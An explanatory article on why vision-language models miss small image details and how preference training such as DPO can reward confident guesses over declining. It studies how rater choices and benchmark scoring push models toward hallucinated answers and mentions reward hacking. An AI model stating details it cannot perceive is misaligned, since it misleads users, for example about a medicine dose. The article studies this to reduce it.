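# Preference optimization on image details a model cannot perceive

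## How an image reaches a model and how preferences train it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers often finish training it with preference optimization, which trains the model to produce answers that human or automatic raters rank higher. Users often ask about details that are too small, blurred or hidden for the model to make out. The model can then say that it cannot tell, or it can guess, and preference training may make either response more likely. How much the training can achieve depends on how much of the detail is left when the model starts to answer.

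A phone photograph of a shopping street might be 4,032 pixels wide and 3,024 high and include a shop sign with capital letters 36 pixels tall. A person who enlarges the picture can read the sign easily, but LLaVA-1.5 can't, mostly because of the pixel sizes involved. LLaVA-1.5 is an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023).

### From photograph to vectors

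*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a book-length introduction to vision-language models, divides them into three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), a connector converts the vectors into a form the language model can use, and the language model generates the text.

Before any of these parts runs, software resizes the picture. LLaVA-1.5 accepts only images of 336 by 336 pixels, so the software pads the photograph to a square and then shrinks it. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes this procedure. Shrinking the square from 4,032 pixels per side to 336 makes everything in the photograph 12 times smaller in each dimension, so the 36-pixel letters end up 3 pixels tall.

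The encoder then cuts the small square into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, 576 in all, each 14 pixels on a side. (For this photograph, 144 of them contain only padding.) One patch covers 168 by 168 pixels of the original, enough for a short word and some of the wall around it. The encoder produces one vector for each patch. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, whose connector was a single matrix $W$ that multiplied the encoder's output $Z$ to give $H = WZ$, a sequence of vectors each as long as those the language model uses for words. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead. The language model receives these vectors and the question, but no pixels, and predicts its answer one word-piece at a time.

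### What current models receive

Newer models accept far larger images, and their developers publish the limits. Anthropic's *Vision* guide lists a maximum of 2,576 pixels on the long side and 4,784 patches of 28 by 28 pixels for Claude models from version 4.7 on. The limits for older models are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 patches. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra says that the default setting keeps images at full size but rejects any above 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, while the "high" setting shrinks them to at most 2,500 patches. Google's *Media resolution* page gives image sizes only in tokens, the units a model reads. Gemini 3 and 4 use 1,120 tokens per image by default, with settings from 280 to 2,240.

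Google does not publish how many pixels a token covers. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) estimates from reading tests that Gemini 3.8 Flash, by default, behaves as if it kept about 2,300 pixels on the long side of a 12-megapixel photograph. The street sign results below use that estimate.

| Model and setting | Size of the photograph on arrival | Height of a 36-pixel letter |
|---|---|---|
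| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 252, plus padding | 3 pixels |
| Claude, 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 20 pixels |
| Claude, older models | about 1,270 × 952 | 11 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,032 × 3,024 | 36 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 1,824 × 1,368 | 16 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | about 2,300 wide (estimate) | about 21 pixels |

The patch budget usually matters more than the limit on the long side. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of a scanned A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Both sides are under the 1,568-pixel limit, but the page needs 2,145 patches, which is over the budget, so an older Claude model receives it shrunk to 924 by 1,307.

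All the current models in the table should be able to read this sign. Vohra and Xu tested seven models on random five-character codes, printed at ten sizes on plain gray images, and recorded the letter height at which each model read half the codes exactly. On a small image that no service shrinks, that height was 6 pixels or less for every model. The smallest letters tested were 4 pixels tall, which is taller than the sign's letters are when they reach LLaVA-1.5. On an image of 4,096 by 3,072 pixels, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 6.5 pixels tall and Gemini 3.8 Flash needed 7.5. At 8,000 by 6,000, they needed 12.0 and 13.2. In a drone photograph of that size, a car 20 pixels wide is only about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude, and OpenAI rejects the photograph by default.

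So the problem has moved to smaller details and larger images. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, put it into a formula. An object $m$ pixels across, in an image that arrives at scale $s$ and that the model cuts into patches $t$ pixels wide, spans

$$S = \frac{ms}{t}$$

patches per side. Going by letter height, the sign in LLaVA-1.5 has an $S$ of 3/14, or about 0.2. In their tests, which asked models to find every copy of a symbol, the share found rose gradually with $S$, and the value at which a model found half of them ran from below 0.3 to 1.28, depending on the model. A model's perceptual limit, the point below which a detail leaves too little trace in the input or encoding for the model to tell it from its alternatives, is therefore more of a slope than an edge. Bigger budgets move it slowly, too: doubling the number of patches raises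 the $S$ that a whole image can reach by at most 41%.

### Absent, lost and unused details

A model can miss the sign for three reasons that look identical from outside.

The detail may be absent from the photograph because fog hid the sign, the camera shook, or a van was parked in the way. Enlarging the image doesn't recover the detail, and a person can't see it either.

A detail in the photograph may be lost before it reaches the language model. Resizing is the most obvious cause, and Shi and colleagues prove that interpolating the shrunken image cannot restore what resizing removed, whereas a new crop from the original can. The vision encoder also loses detail. In *How Well Can Vision Language Models See Image Details?*, Gou, Felemban and colleagues (2024) trained models to report the values of individual pixels. The predictions were imprecise when they trained only the connector and the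 language model, and much better when they adapted the vision encoder too. Whether the connector loses detail is more disputed. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compared each image's nearest neighbors before and after the connector, found that the rankings diverged by 40 to 60%, and traced some failures on detailed questions to the information lost there. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found most of the relevant information intact on both sides of the connector, but its test images were very simple, such as two circles that might overlap. A connector might well preserve that much information and still lose a detail as small as a letter.

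A detail can also reach the language model and go unused. In the circle test, a simple classifier could recover the right answer from the vectors the language model received, but the language model still got it wrong. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied pictures that contradict expectation, such as an ostrich edited to have three legs. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 11.6% of these questions correctly before fine-tuning on such pictures and 65.2% afterward. Transplanting just the language model's fine-tuned layers into the original model reproduced the whole gain. The experiment shows that a model can fail to use visual evidence it has received and that training can bring that evidence into use. It doesn't show how often this happens near the perceptual limit, because a third leg is not a small detail.

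Training the language model alone can help only with unused details. Suppose two photographs differ only in a sign, which reads BAKERY in one and BARBERS in the other, and that resizing and encoding turn both into the same vectors $Z$. The language model computes the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $q$ as $p(y \mid Z, q)$, so for the same question it must give "BAKERY" the same probability for both photographs. Training can raise or lower that probability only for both at once. It can teach the model to guess from evidence such as loaves in the window, or to answer that the sign is illegible, but not to read the sign. A better encoder, a larger image or a crop can recover a lost detail, but nothing can recover an absent one.

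In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how common each failure is. They took wrong answers that a close-up of the right region corrected, which deliberately excludes details missing from the original image, and looked for the smallest change that would also correct them. The models first received images with about one-seventeenth of the original's pixels. Depending on the benchmark, 23 to 50% of these failures required new pixels. Enlarging the pixels that the model had already received, so that they covered more patches, fixed 47 to 73%. Showing the language model the region's existing vectors a second time fixed only 4 to 19%.

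That makes lost details look much more common than unused ones, though the last figure probably undercounts unused details. Repeating a vector is a weak way to get a language model to use it, and fine-tuning might extract more. The street sign is a clearer case of a lost detail than most of theirs, because LLaVA-1.5 receives 1/144 of the pixels the camera recorded. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, similarly distinguish failures of "perception" from failures of "perceptual processing", and aim their preference training only at the latter.

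### What a model can answer

A model that cannot read the sign can still produce a fluent sentence about it. A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. *HallE-Control* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sorts hallucinations about objects into three types: nonexistent objects, wrong attributes such as color or size, and wrong relations between objects. Misreading a sign is closest to a wrong attribute. If the model correctly guesses BAKERY without being able to read the sign, the guess is not a hallucination under this definition, because the photograph supports it. A test that compares answers with photographs will therefore count a lucky guess as a success.

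Declining, or abstention, means saying that a question cannot be answered from the image. A model that declines every question never hallucinates but is useless, so anyone who measures abstention also has to measure false abstention, which is declining a question that can be answered from the image.

The hedged answer lies between the two. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence should be correct. The confidence a model states in words can differ from its internal confidence, which is the probability it gives its chosen answer. Calibration also does not require perception. A model that has read nothing, picks among four equally likely shop names and reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

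Interpreting a confidence number requires knowing what it refers to. When the codes in Vohra and Xu's exam were far too small to read, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reported high confidence, in 98% of cases, in their judgment that the code was unreadable. Without that context, the figure could be mistaken for severe overconfidence in reading the codes.

### From rankings to a trained model

Preference training starts from a model that already follows instructions. The prompt $x$ consists of an image and a question. The model produces two or more answers, and a rater ranks them. Each comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of a preferred answer $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the "loser"). For the street sign, one answer might be "The sign reads BAKERY" and the other "The sign is too small to read". Developers also make pairs by having a person or a stronger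 model correct a flawed answer, or by planting errors in a good one.

To learn from such pairs, developers need a model of how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula. It assumes that every answer has a score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that a larger gap in score makes the preference more predictable:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

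The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The rewards are the numbers that best fit the raters' choices, and the formula has no term for whether a response is true.

One route from here is to fit a reward model, a second network $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ that scores answers. Training adjusts $\phi$ to minimize $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, averaged over all pairs. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the vision-language model itself to maximize

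$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's answers, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers from the model in training. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, training could push the model toward any odd answer that the reward model overrates.

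The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{C(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $C(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Training reweights the answers that the reference model already gives. Say the reference model declines once for every 50 times it guesses, and raters' choices give declining a reward 0.2 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of declining rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, and the model declines roughly 13% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is only 1.5.

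Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log C(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $C(x)$ cancels. Putting the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

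$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs, and the other symbols mean what they did before. Each fraction is an answer's current probability divided by its probability when training began. At the first step both fractions equal 1, so the bracket inside $\sigma$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. Suppose the rater preferred "too small to read". If training doubles the probability of that answer and halves that of "BAKERY", then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.626. If the rater had preferred "BAKERY", the opposite changes would lower the loss by the same amount. The image enters only as part of $x$, and no term in the loss depends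 on whether either answer matches it.

The pull towards the reference model matters for teaching a model to decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO can barely learn a preferred answer that the reference model would almost never give, because the fraction for $y_w$ becomes enormous, the pair counts as already learned, and the update shrinks to nothing. This happens only after training has raised the answer's probability far above its starting point. At the first step the fraction is 1, however rare the answer, and the pair carries full weight. A more practical obstacle comes earlier, when developers collect the pairs. If the answers are sampled from a model that always guesses at illegible signs, the rater can only choose which guess to reward.

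## What raters' choices reward when the model cannot see the detail

Suppose developers have collected preference pairs that each compare a guess at the sign's text with "The sign is too small to read". Raters see the original photograph when they choose, and many of them can read the sign. The model can't read it, so it has to learn a single response for all the photographs that look the same to it.

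### One response for many photographs

Take every photograph that reaches the language model as the same vectors $Z$, each with the same question. For each such prompt $x$, let $w(x)$ be the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$. The bracket inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities that the model gives the two answers, so it takes one value, $h$, for the whole group. The average loss over the group is

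$$-\big[\bar w \log \sigma(h) + (1-\bar w)\log(1-\sigma(h))\big]$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of $w(x)$. This expression reaches its minimum at $\sigma(h) = \bar w$. The individual photographs have dropped out, and training can fit only the average preference.

Suppose 70% of the photographs in the group show BAKERY and 30% show BARBERS, and every rater reads the sign and picks the right word. BAKERY then wins 70% of the comparisons. If the model initially gave the two words equal probability, training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the odds of BAKERY to $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1. The model now gives BAKERY a probability of 99.98%, so it answers BAKERY for practically every photograph and is wrong about 30% of them.

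Overconfidence tends to be higher after preference training. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared successive checkpoints of four open language models on 500 multiple-choice questions. The gap between the probability a model gave its chosen option and the model's accuracy was 9.3 percentage points larger after preference optimization than before. This result is consistent with the arithmetic above but doesn't confirm it, because the models read only text and the comparison was observational.

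Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters but is not an input to the system that learns from them. Their cases include details that are visible to a person but not to the system. They prove that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward function, preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer an answer to the alternatives.

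The averaging covers only photographs the model cannot tell apart at all. A model that can't read a sign may still detect that the sign is tiny or blurred, so sharp and blurred signs fall into different groups. Training can then teach it to decline to read the blurred ones if raters prefer that on average.

### Teachers who see more than the learner

A version of this problem arises in imitation learning, in which a learner copies a teacher's actions. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves that a learner with less information than its teacher learns the average of the teacher's actions across all the situations that look the same to the learner.

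In their main example, an agent faces several doors. The first opens only with a long code and earns 1 point. One of the others, which changes at random, earns 2 points, and each of the rest loses 2. The teacher knows which door earns 2 points and always opens it, so the learner ends up choosing at random among the doors that need no code. With four doors, it loses two-thirds of a point per round on average. It could earn 1 point per round by opening the first door, but the teacher never demonstrates this.

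A person who can read a sign in an image has no reason to write "too small to read" in a training answer, so these answers don't show the model when to decline. They also don't show it how to look more closely. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that experts who already have a piece of information never show how to search for it. Imitation can even produce something like a visual hallucination. In an example from *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a person walks around an obstacle that a robot's sensors miss, and the robot learns to make the same detour where there is no obstacle.

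Several remedies limit the teacher. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, train the teacher on a representation that contains only what both teacher and student can observe. They also stop the teacher's rewards from altering this representation, because otherwise private information leaks back in. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) instead penalizes the teacher for actions that the student cannot match. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) applies the idea to language-model agents and notes that extra information improves the teacher's performance but makes the teacher harder to imitate. Weihs and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and have the student imitate it only where the student can reproduce its actions, and learn from rewards elsewhere.

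In preference training, unlike imitation, the rater judges answers that the model produced, so a wrong guess can lose to declining to answer even if the rater would never have written that response. The model still learns an average, but the average may favor declining.

### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and declining earns 0. If the model's best guess is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average, which is more than declining earns only if

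$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Che, Yuan and colleagues call the right-hand side Chow's threshold in *Abstention as an Action* (2026), after C. K. Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems. The threshold is 50% when $L = 1$, 75% when $L = 3$ and 90% when $L = 9$. If the model guesses a digit correctly 40% of the time, guessing is worthwhile only if the penalty for an error is less than two-thirds of a point.

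Developers who choose point values therefore also choose a threshold, whether or not they mean to. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *TIAR* that the common scheme of 1 for right, 0 for declining and −1 for wrong sets this threshold at 50% for every question. Chow's rule describes the best response to a scoring scheme, but training may not reach it. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained with an error penalty drifts toward declining every question.

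With $L = 0$, any chance of being right justifies a guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this case to explain hallucination. Most benchmarks mark answers right or wrong and give zero for declining to answer, the same as for an error, so declining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit. They argue that the whole development process favors guessing because developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models.

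In the published version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add a demonstration. They asked models factual questions twice and had them decline whenever the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when the scoring deducted a point for each error, but it lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix.

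The argument depends only on how likely the guess is to be right, so it applies to an illegible digit as well as to an obscure birthday. However, none of the ten benchmarks is devoted to images.

### Replies to the argument about grading

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) narrows the argument. Guessing strictly beats declining on multiple-choice questions, because a random guess has a real chance of success. On open-ended questions, guessing is better only if the model has some evidence. A blind guess at one digit in an image is right about 10% of the time, but a blind guess at a license plate with six random letters and digits is right about once in two billion tries. Even a tiny penalty for errors would make declining the better response to the plate.

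*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tries to separate two causes of hallucination, lack of capability and bad incentives, by comparing obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally incapable in both cases, but the honest answer differs. Kalai and colleagues name both causes, but their analysis does not separate them empirically. The two are also hard to separate in tests on images, because a model may guess at a sign out of a trained habit or because nothing in its input marks the sign as illegible.

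Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how its answers will be scored. The four frontier models they tested declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below a model that declines everything. Moon found a weaker effect in 12 checkpoints of open text models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A prompt line limiting replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions declined from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have raised the share further, but it fell by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was right. At least in small models, then, stating the error penalty in the prompt is a poor substitute for training on it.

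### Rankings leave out the cost of an error

Raters' choices enter the preference-training loss directly, whereas benchmark scores affect training only through developers' decisions. A very careful rater opens the original photograph, reads the digit, and ranks a correct guess first, declining to answer second, and a wrong guess last. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, gives the same order but, as Kalai and colleagues point out, assigns no numerical values to the three outcomes.

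Such raters prefer a guess to declining exactly when the guess is right. A guess therefore wins with probability $p$, so training favors guessing whenever $p$ is above one-half, regardless of $L$. Suppose a user photographs a medicine label, and the model's best reading of the dose is right with probability 0.6. If a correct answer gains 1 point and an error loses 9, guessing scores $0.6 - 0.4 \times 9 = -3$ points on average, but it still wins 60% of comparisons against declining.

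When raters are less consistent, their choices partly reflect the size of the penalty for a wrong guess. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the points as rewards, the guess wins with probability $p\,\sigma(1) + (1-p)\,\sigma(-L)$. The threshold for $p$ above which training favors guessing then lies between the other two.

| Cost of an error ($L$) | Chow's rule | Raters who follow Bradley–Terry | Raters who never deviate from the ranking |
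|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 66% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 68% | 50% |

However large $L$ becomes, the third column stays below 69%, because a wrong guess cannot do worse than lose every comparison. Noisier raters would give a better threshold. If the rewards for all three kinds of answer were so close that raters chose almost at random, win rates would be nearly proportional to rewards, and the threshold would approach Chow's. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, find the same discrepancy when raters differ in taste. DPO fits average win rates, which do not generally match the win rates that the average reward would produce.

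Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit when the comparisons have hidden context. In their example, most users of an assistant for college applicants have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. A minority would benefit greatly from the information, but training on comparisons teaches the assistant to leave it out. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) studies unlimited comparisons without noise or bias, so any failure it finds must come from using rankings at all.

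Numerical ratings avoid this in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting ratings by least squares recovers the average benefit. If raters agreed to score right answers 1, declining 0 and wrong answers −9, their ratings would therefore supply what Chow's rule needs.

### A digit the model cannot read

Many raters will not check so carefully. Suppose a model's best guess at a digit in a house number is right with probability 0.4. A share $k$ of raters check the original photograph and rank the answers as above. The rest don't check, and prefer the specific answer 80% of the time. (The 80% is an assumption, but studies have measured such preferences.) The guess then wins a share

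$$w = 0.4k + 0.8(1-k) = 0.8 - 0.4k$$

of its comparisons with declining. Declining wins the majority only if more than 75% of raters check.

Suppose the model initially guesses nine times for every time it declines. At DPO's optimum, the odds of guessing are the starting odds times $(w/(1-w))^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, they become

$$9\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{10}$$

| Raters who check ($k$) | Comparisons the guess wins ($w$) | How often the model guesses, $\beta = 0.1$ | How often the model guesses, $\beta = 0.5$ |
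|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | over 99.99% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 75% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 44% | 45% | 85% |
| 100% | 40% | 13.5% | 80% |

With $\beta = 0.1$, small changes in the share of raters who check produce large changes in how often the model guesses, and it declines more often than it guesses only if that share is at least 89%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the pull toward the reference model is so strong that the model still guesses 80% of the time when every rater checks.

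If the model's guess is correct with probability $p$ below one-half, and raters who don't check prefer the specific answer with probability $s$, the share of raters who check must exceed $(s - 0.5)/(s - p)$ for declining to be favored overall. For a digit the model cannot make out, $p$ is about 0.1, so with $s = 0.8$ about 43% of raters must check. The required share approaches 100% as $p$ approaches one-half, and above one-half raters favor the guess even if they all check perfectly. Declining is therefore harder to reward for half-legible digits than for completely illegible ones.

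These figures assume unlimited comparisons, training that reaches the optimum, and checks that never go wrong. They also assume that raters are equally likely to check right and wrong guesses, and that the model can set its probabilities for this input without changing those for any other. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) stresses the last condition, since the formula for the optimum holds for a policy that stores a separate probability for every answer to every prompt. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so rewards for naming sharp digits may also make it name blurred ones.

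### When raters see no more than the model

The detail in the example is lost, but raters can recover it from the original photograph. If mud covers the digit, the detail is absent, and a rater who checks finds nothing to support any guess. If raters who check always prefer declining, the guess wins only $0.8(1-k)$ of the comparisons, and declining wins the majority once more than 37.5% of raters check. If half of them check and $\beta = 0.1$, the model guesses 13.5% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the lost digit.

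The whole difference comes from the raters' better view of the lost digit, which lets them reward lucky guesses. Developers could remove that advantage by showing raters the image at the size the model receives, much as Mammadov and colleagues restrict their teacher to what the student can observe. But raters might then reject good inferences from context, such as a house number that follows from the numbers on either side. People and vision encoders also fail on different details, so the model may be able to read a digit in the small image that a rater cannot.

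### A reward model that sees the detail

Replacing DPO with a separate reward model does not change the resulting policy if both methods use the same shrunken image and penalize departures from the reference model equally. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that this holds even when raters disagree.

A reward model that receives the original photograph can learn different rewards for right and wrong guesses. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which DPO leaves the model where it started, while a more flexible reward model leads to a better policy. In the digit example, though, the extra information makes guessing more common. With 90% of raters checking, a right guess wins 98% of its comparisons with declining and a wrong guess wins 8%. The Bradley–Terry rewards that match these rates, relative to declining, are 3.89 and −2.44. The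 model being trained can't tell which case it is in, so the reward for guessing averages out to

$$0.4 \times 3.89 - 0.6 \times 2.44 \approx 0.09$$

This is positive, so training favors the guess. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model guesses 96% of the time, compared with 45% under DPO. Training favors declining only if about 93% of raters check. Right guesses earn a high reward because raters who check and raters who don't both tend to choose them, whereas the two groups disagree about wrong guesses.

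Because such a reward model can distinguish right guesses from wrong ones, developers can replace its rewards with their own points. If a right guess scores 1, not guessing scores 0 and a wrong guess scores −1, the average reward for guessing is −0.2, and the model being trained guesses 55% of the time. If a wrong guess scores −3 instead, it almost never guesses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer another option for reward models that lack relevant information. Their reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer, and developers can train on the low end of that range. This should favor declining over guessing, because the reward for a guess depends on a digit the reward model can't see, while the reward for declining varies less. They tested the method only on text, where the hidden context was whether raters had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. A standard reward model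 preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. Scoring answers near the bottom of the range reduced this to 13.4% for one version of their model, with 66.2% accuracy in judging helpfulness instead of 68.2%.

### Coarser answers

A model that reads a blurred digit in a house number can name one digit, decline to answer, or give a coarser answer such as "3 or 8". Kalai and colleagues draw a similar contrast between "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn". Suppose the digit is a 3 with probability 0.4, an 8 with probability 0.3 and something else with probability 0.3. Suppose also that every rater checks the answers and ranks a correct specific answer first, then a correct coarse one, then declining, then any wrong answer, and chooses at random between two wrong answers.

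The answer "3" then beats "3 or 8" in 55% of comparisons, "3 or 8" beats declining in 70%, and declining beats "3" in 60%. These preferences are circular, so no set of scores can reproduce them, and the outcome depends on which answers developers show raters. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO ranks answers by how often they beat the other answers sampled for the same prompt. In one of their examples, raising one answer's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

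If the three answers to the house number appear equally often, "3 or 8" ranks first. If 90% of the sampled answers are "3" and the other two make up 5% each, as might happen with a model that usually guesses, declining ranks first.

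## Experiments on training text that names details the model cannot see

Preference training starts from a model that has learned to describe images, mostly by imitating captions. If the caption writers had more information than the model receives, the model may already have learned to name details it can't make out.

Suppose a training caption mentions "a sign reading BAKERY", but resizing has made the sign illegible. Fine-tuning raises the model's probability for each next word of the caption, including "BAKERY". The model learns to give each shop name a probability that matches its share in the captions of photographs with illegible signs, through the same averaging that limits preference training. If 70% of those captions contain BAKERY, the model gives it a probability of 70%. This probability is calibrated, unlike the 99.98% that preference training produced in the same example. But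 the model also learns from the captions to state the name without expressing any doubt.

### Captions that list hidden objects

GPT-4 wrote the detailed captions used to train LLaVA from text alone, using the object labels, box coordinates and short captions that people had attached to photographs in the MSCOCO dataset. Zhai and colleagues inspected such captions and found that GPT-4 had not invented any objects. However, some of the labelled objects were so small, blurred or hidden that people struggled to find them, and GPT-4 had been instructed to include every labelled object.

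To find out what makes models name missing objects, Zhai and colleagues then varied the size of the language model, the amount of training data and the image resolution. They started from CHAIR, a measure from 2018 that compares the objects in a caption with a list of objects known to be in the image. It gives two scores:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{captions}}$$

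Models that write little score better on CHAIR. Only 1.4% of InstructBLIP's captions contained a hallucinated object, for example, but those captions named just 0.8 objects on average. For the new measure, CCEval, models therefore write detailed captions of about 100 words for 100 images. GPT-4 picks out the objects in each caption and compares them with the list. CCEval also measures coverage, the share of listed objects that the caption mentions. On CCEval, 72% of InstructBLIP's captions contained a hallucinated object.

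They used CCEval to compare versions of LLaVA that they had fine-tuned on three datasets. (The paper prints the two CHAIR scores for this test under each other's headings.)

| Training examples | Captions with a hallucinated object | Objects hallucinated | Words per caption | Objects per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 72% | 19.7% | 92 | 9.2 |
| 158,000 | 82% | 25.3% | 110 | 9.3 |
| 2.4 million | 87% | 23.3% | 297 | 18.1 |

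Models trained on more caption data hallucinated more, but the largest dataset also made captions about three times as long, which gave the model more chances to make a mistake. Per object, that model was slightly more accurate than the one trained on 158,000 examples. The first two rows are better matched, but with 100 images, they differ by only ten captions.

Yes-or-no questions avoid the problem of length. When asked whether an object was in a photograph, the version trained on 2.4 million examples said yes 97% of the time and was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. That dataset clearly harmed the model, but the version trained on 158,000 examples did better on the same test than the one trained on 80,000. The results therefore don't support a general rule that more captions mean more hallucination.

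### False alarms in the count

Some of the objects that CHAIR counts as hallucinated are actually in the image. In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 photographs and checked the objects CHAIR flagged by hand. More than 55% of the flags were unjustified.

The CHAIR metric can wrongly count objects as hallucinated for two reasons. First, it matches object words regardless of context, so it counts an orange when a caption mentions orange juice, and a car when the caption says there are no cars. Second, the reference captions omit some objects, such as a laptop's keyboard or a distant traffic light, so CHAIR penalizes a model for correctly mentioning them. Both errors become more common as captions become more detailed.

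GPT-4 should make fewer mistakes of the first kind, but CCEval still depends on a list of objects. Newer tests have the same problem. *Omni-Captioner* (2025) uses fill-in-the-blank questions to catch wrong information about a detail, but it cannot reliably tell an invented detail from a real one missing from the reference. Automatic counts are therefore least trustworthy for small details, which annotators are most likely to skip.

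### Sharper images and better use of them

False alarms matter less when comparing captions of the same length. Zhai and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA on images at three levels of detail. The share of captions with a hallucinated object was 79% at 112 pixels per side, 74% at 224 and 64% at 336, while the captions stayed between 109 and 113 words long. For the lowest level, they shrank each image to 112 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed detail without changing the encoder's input size.

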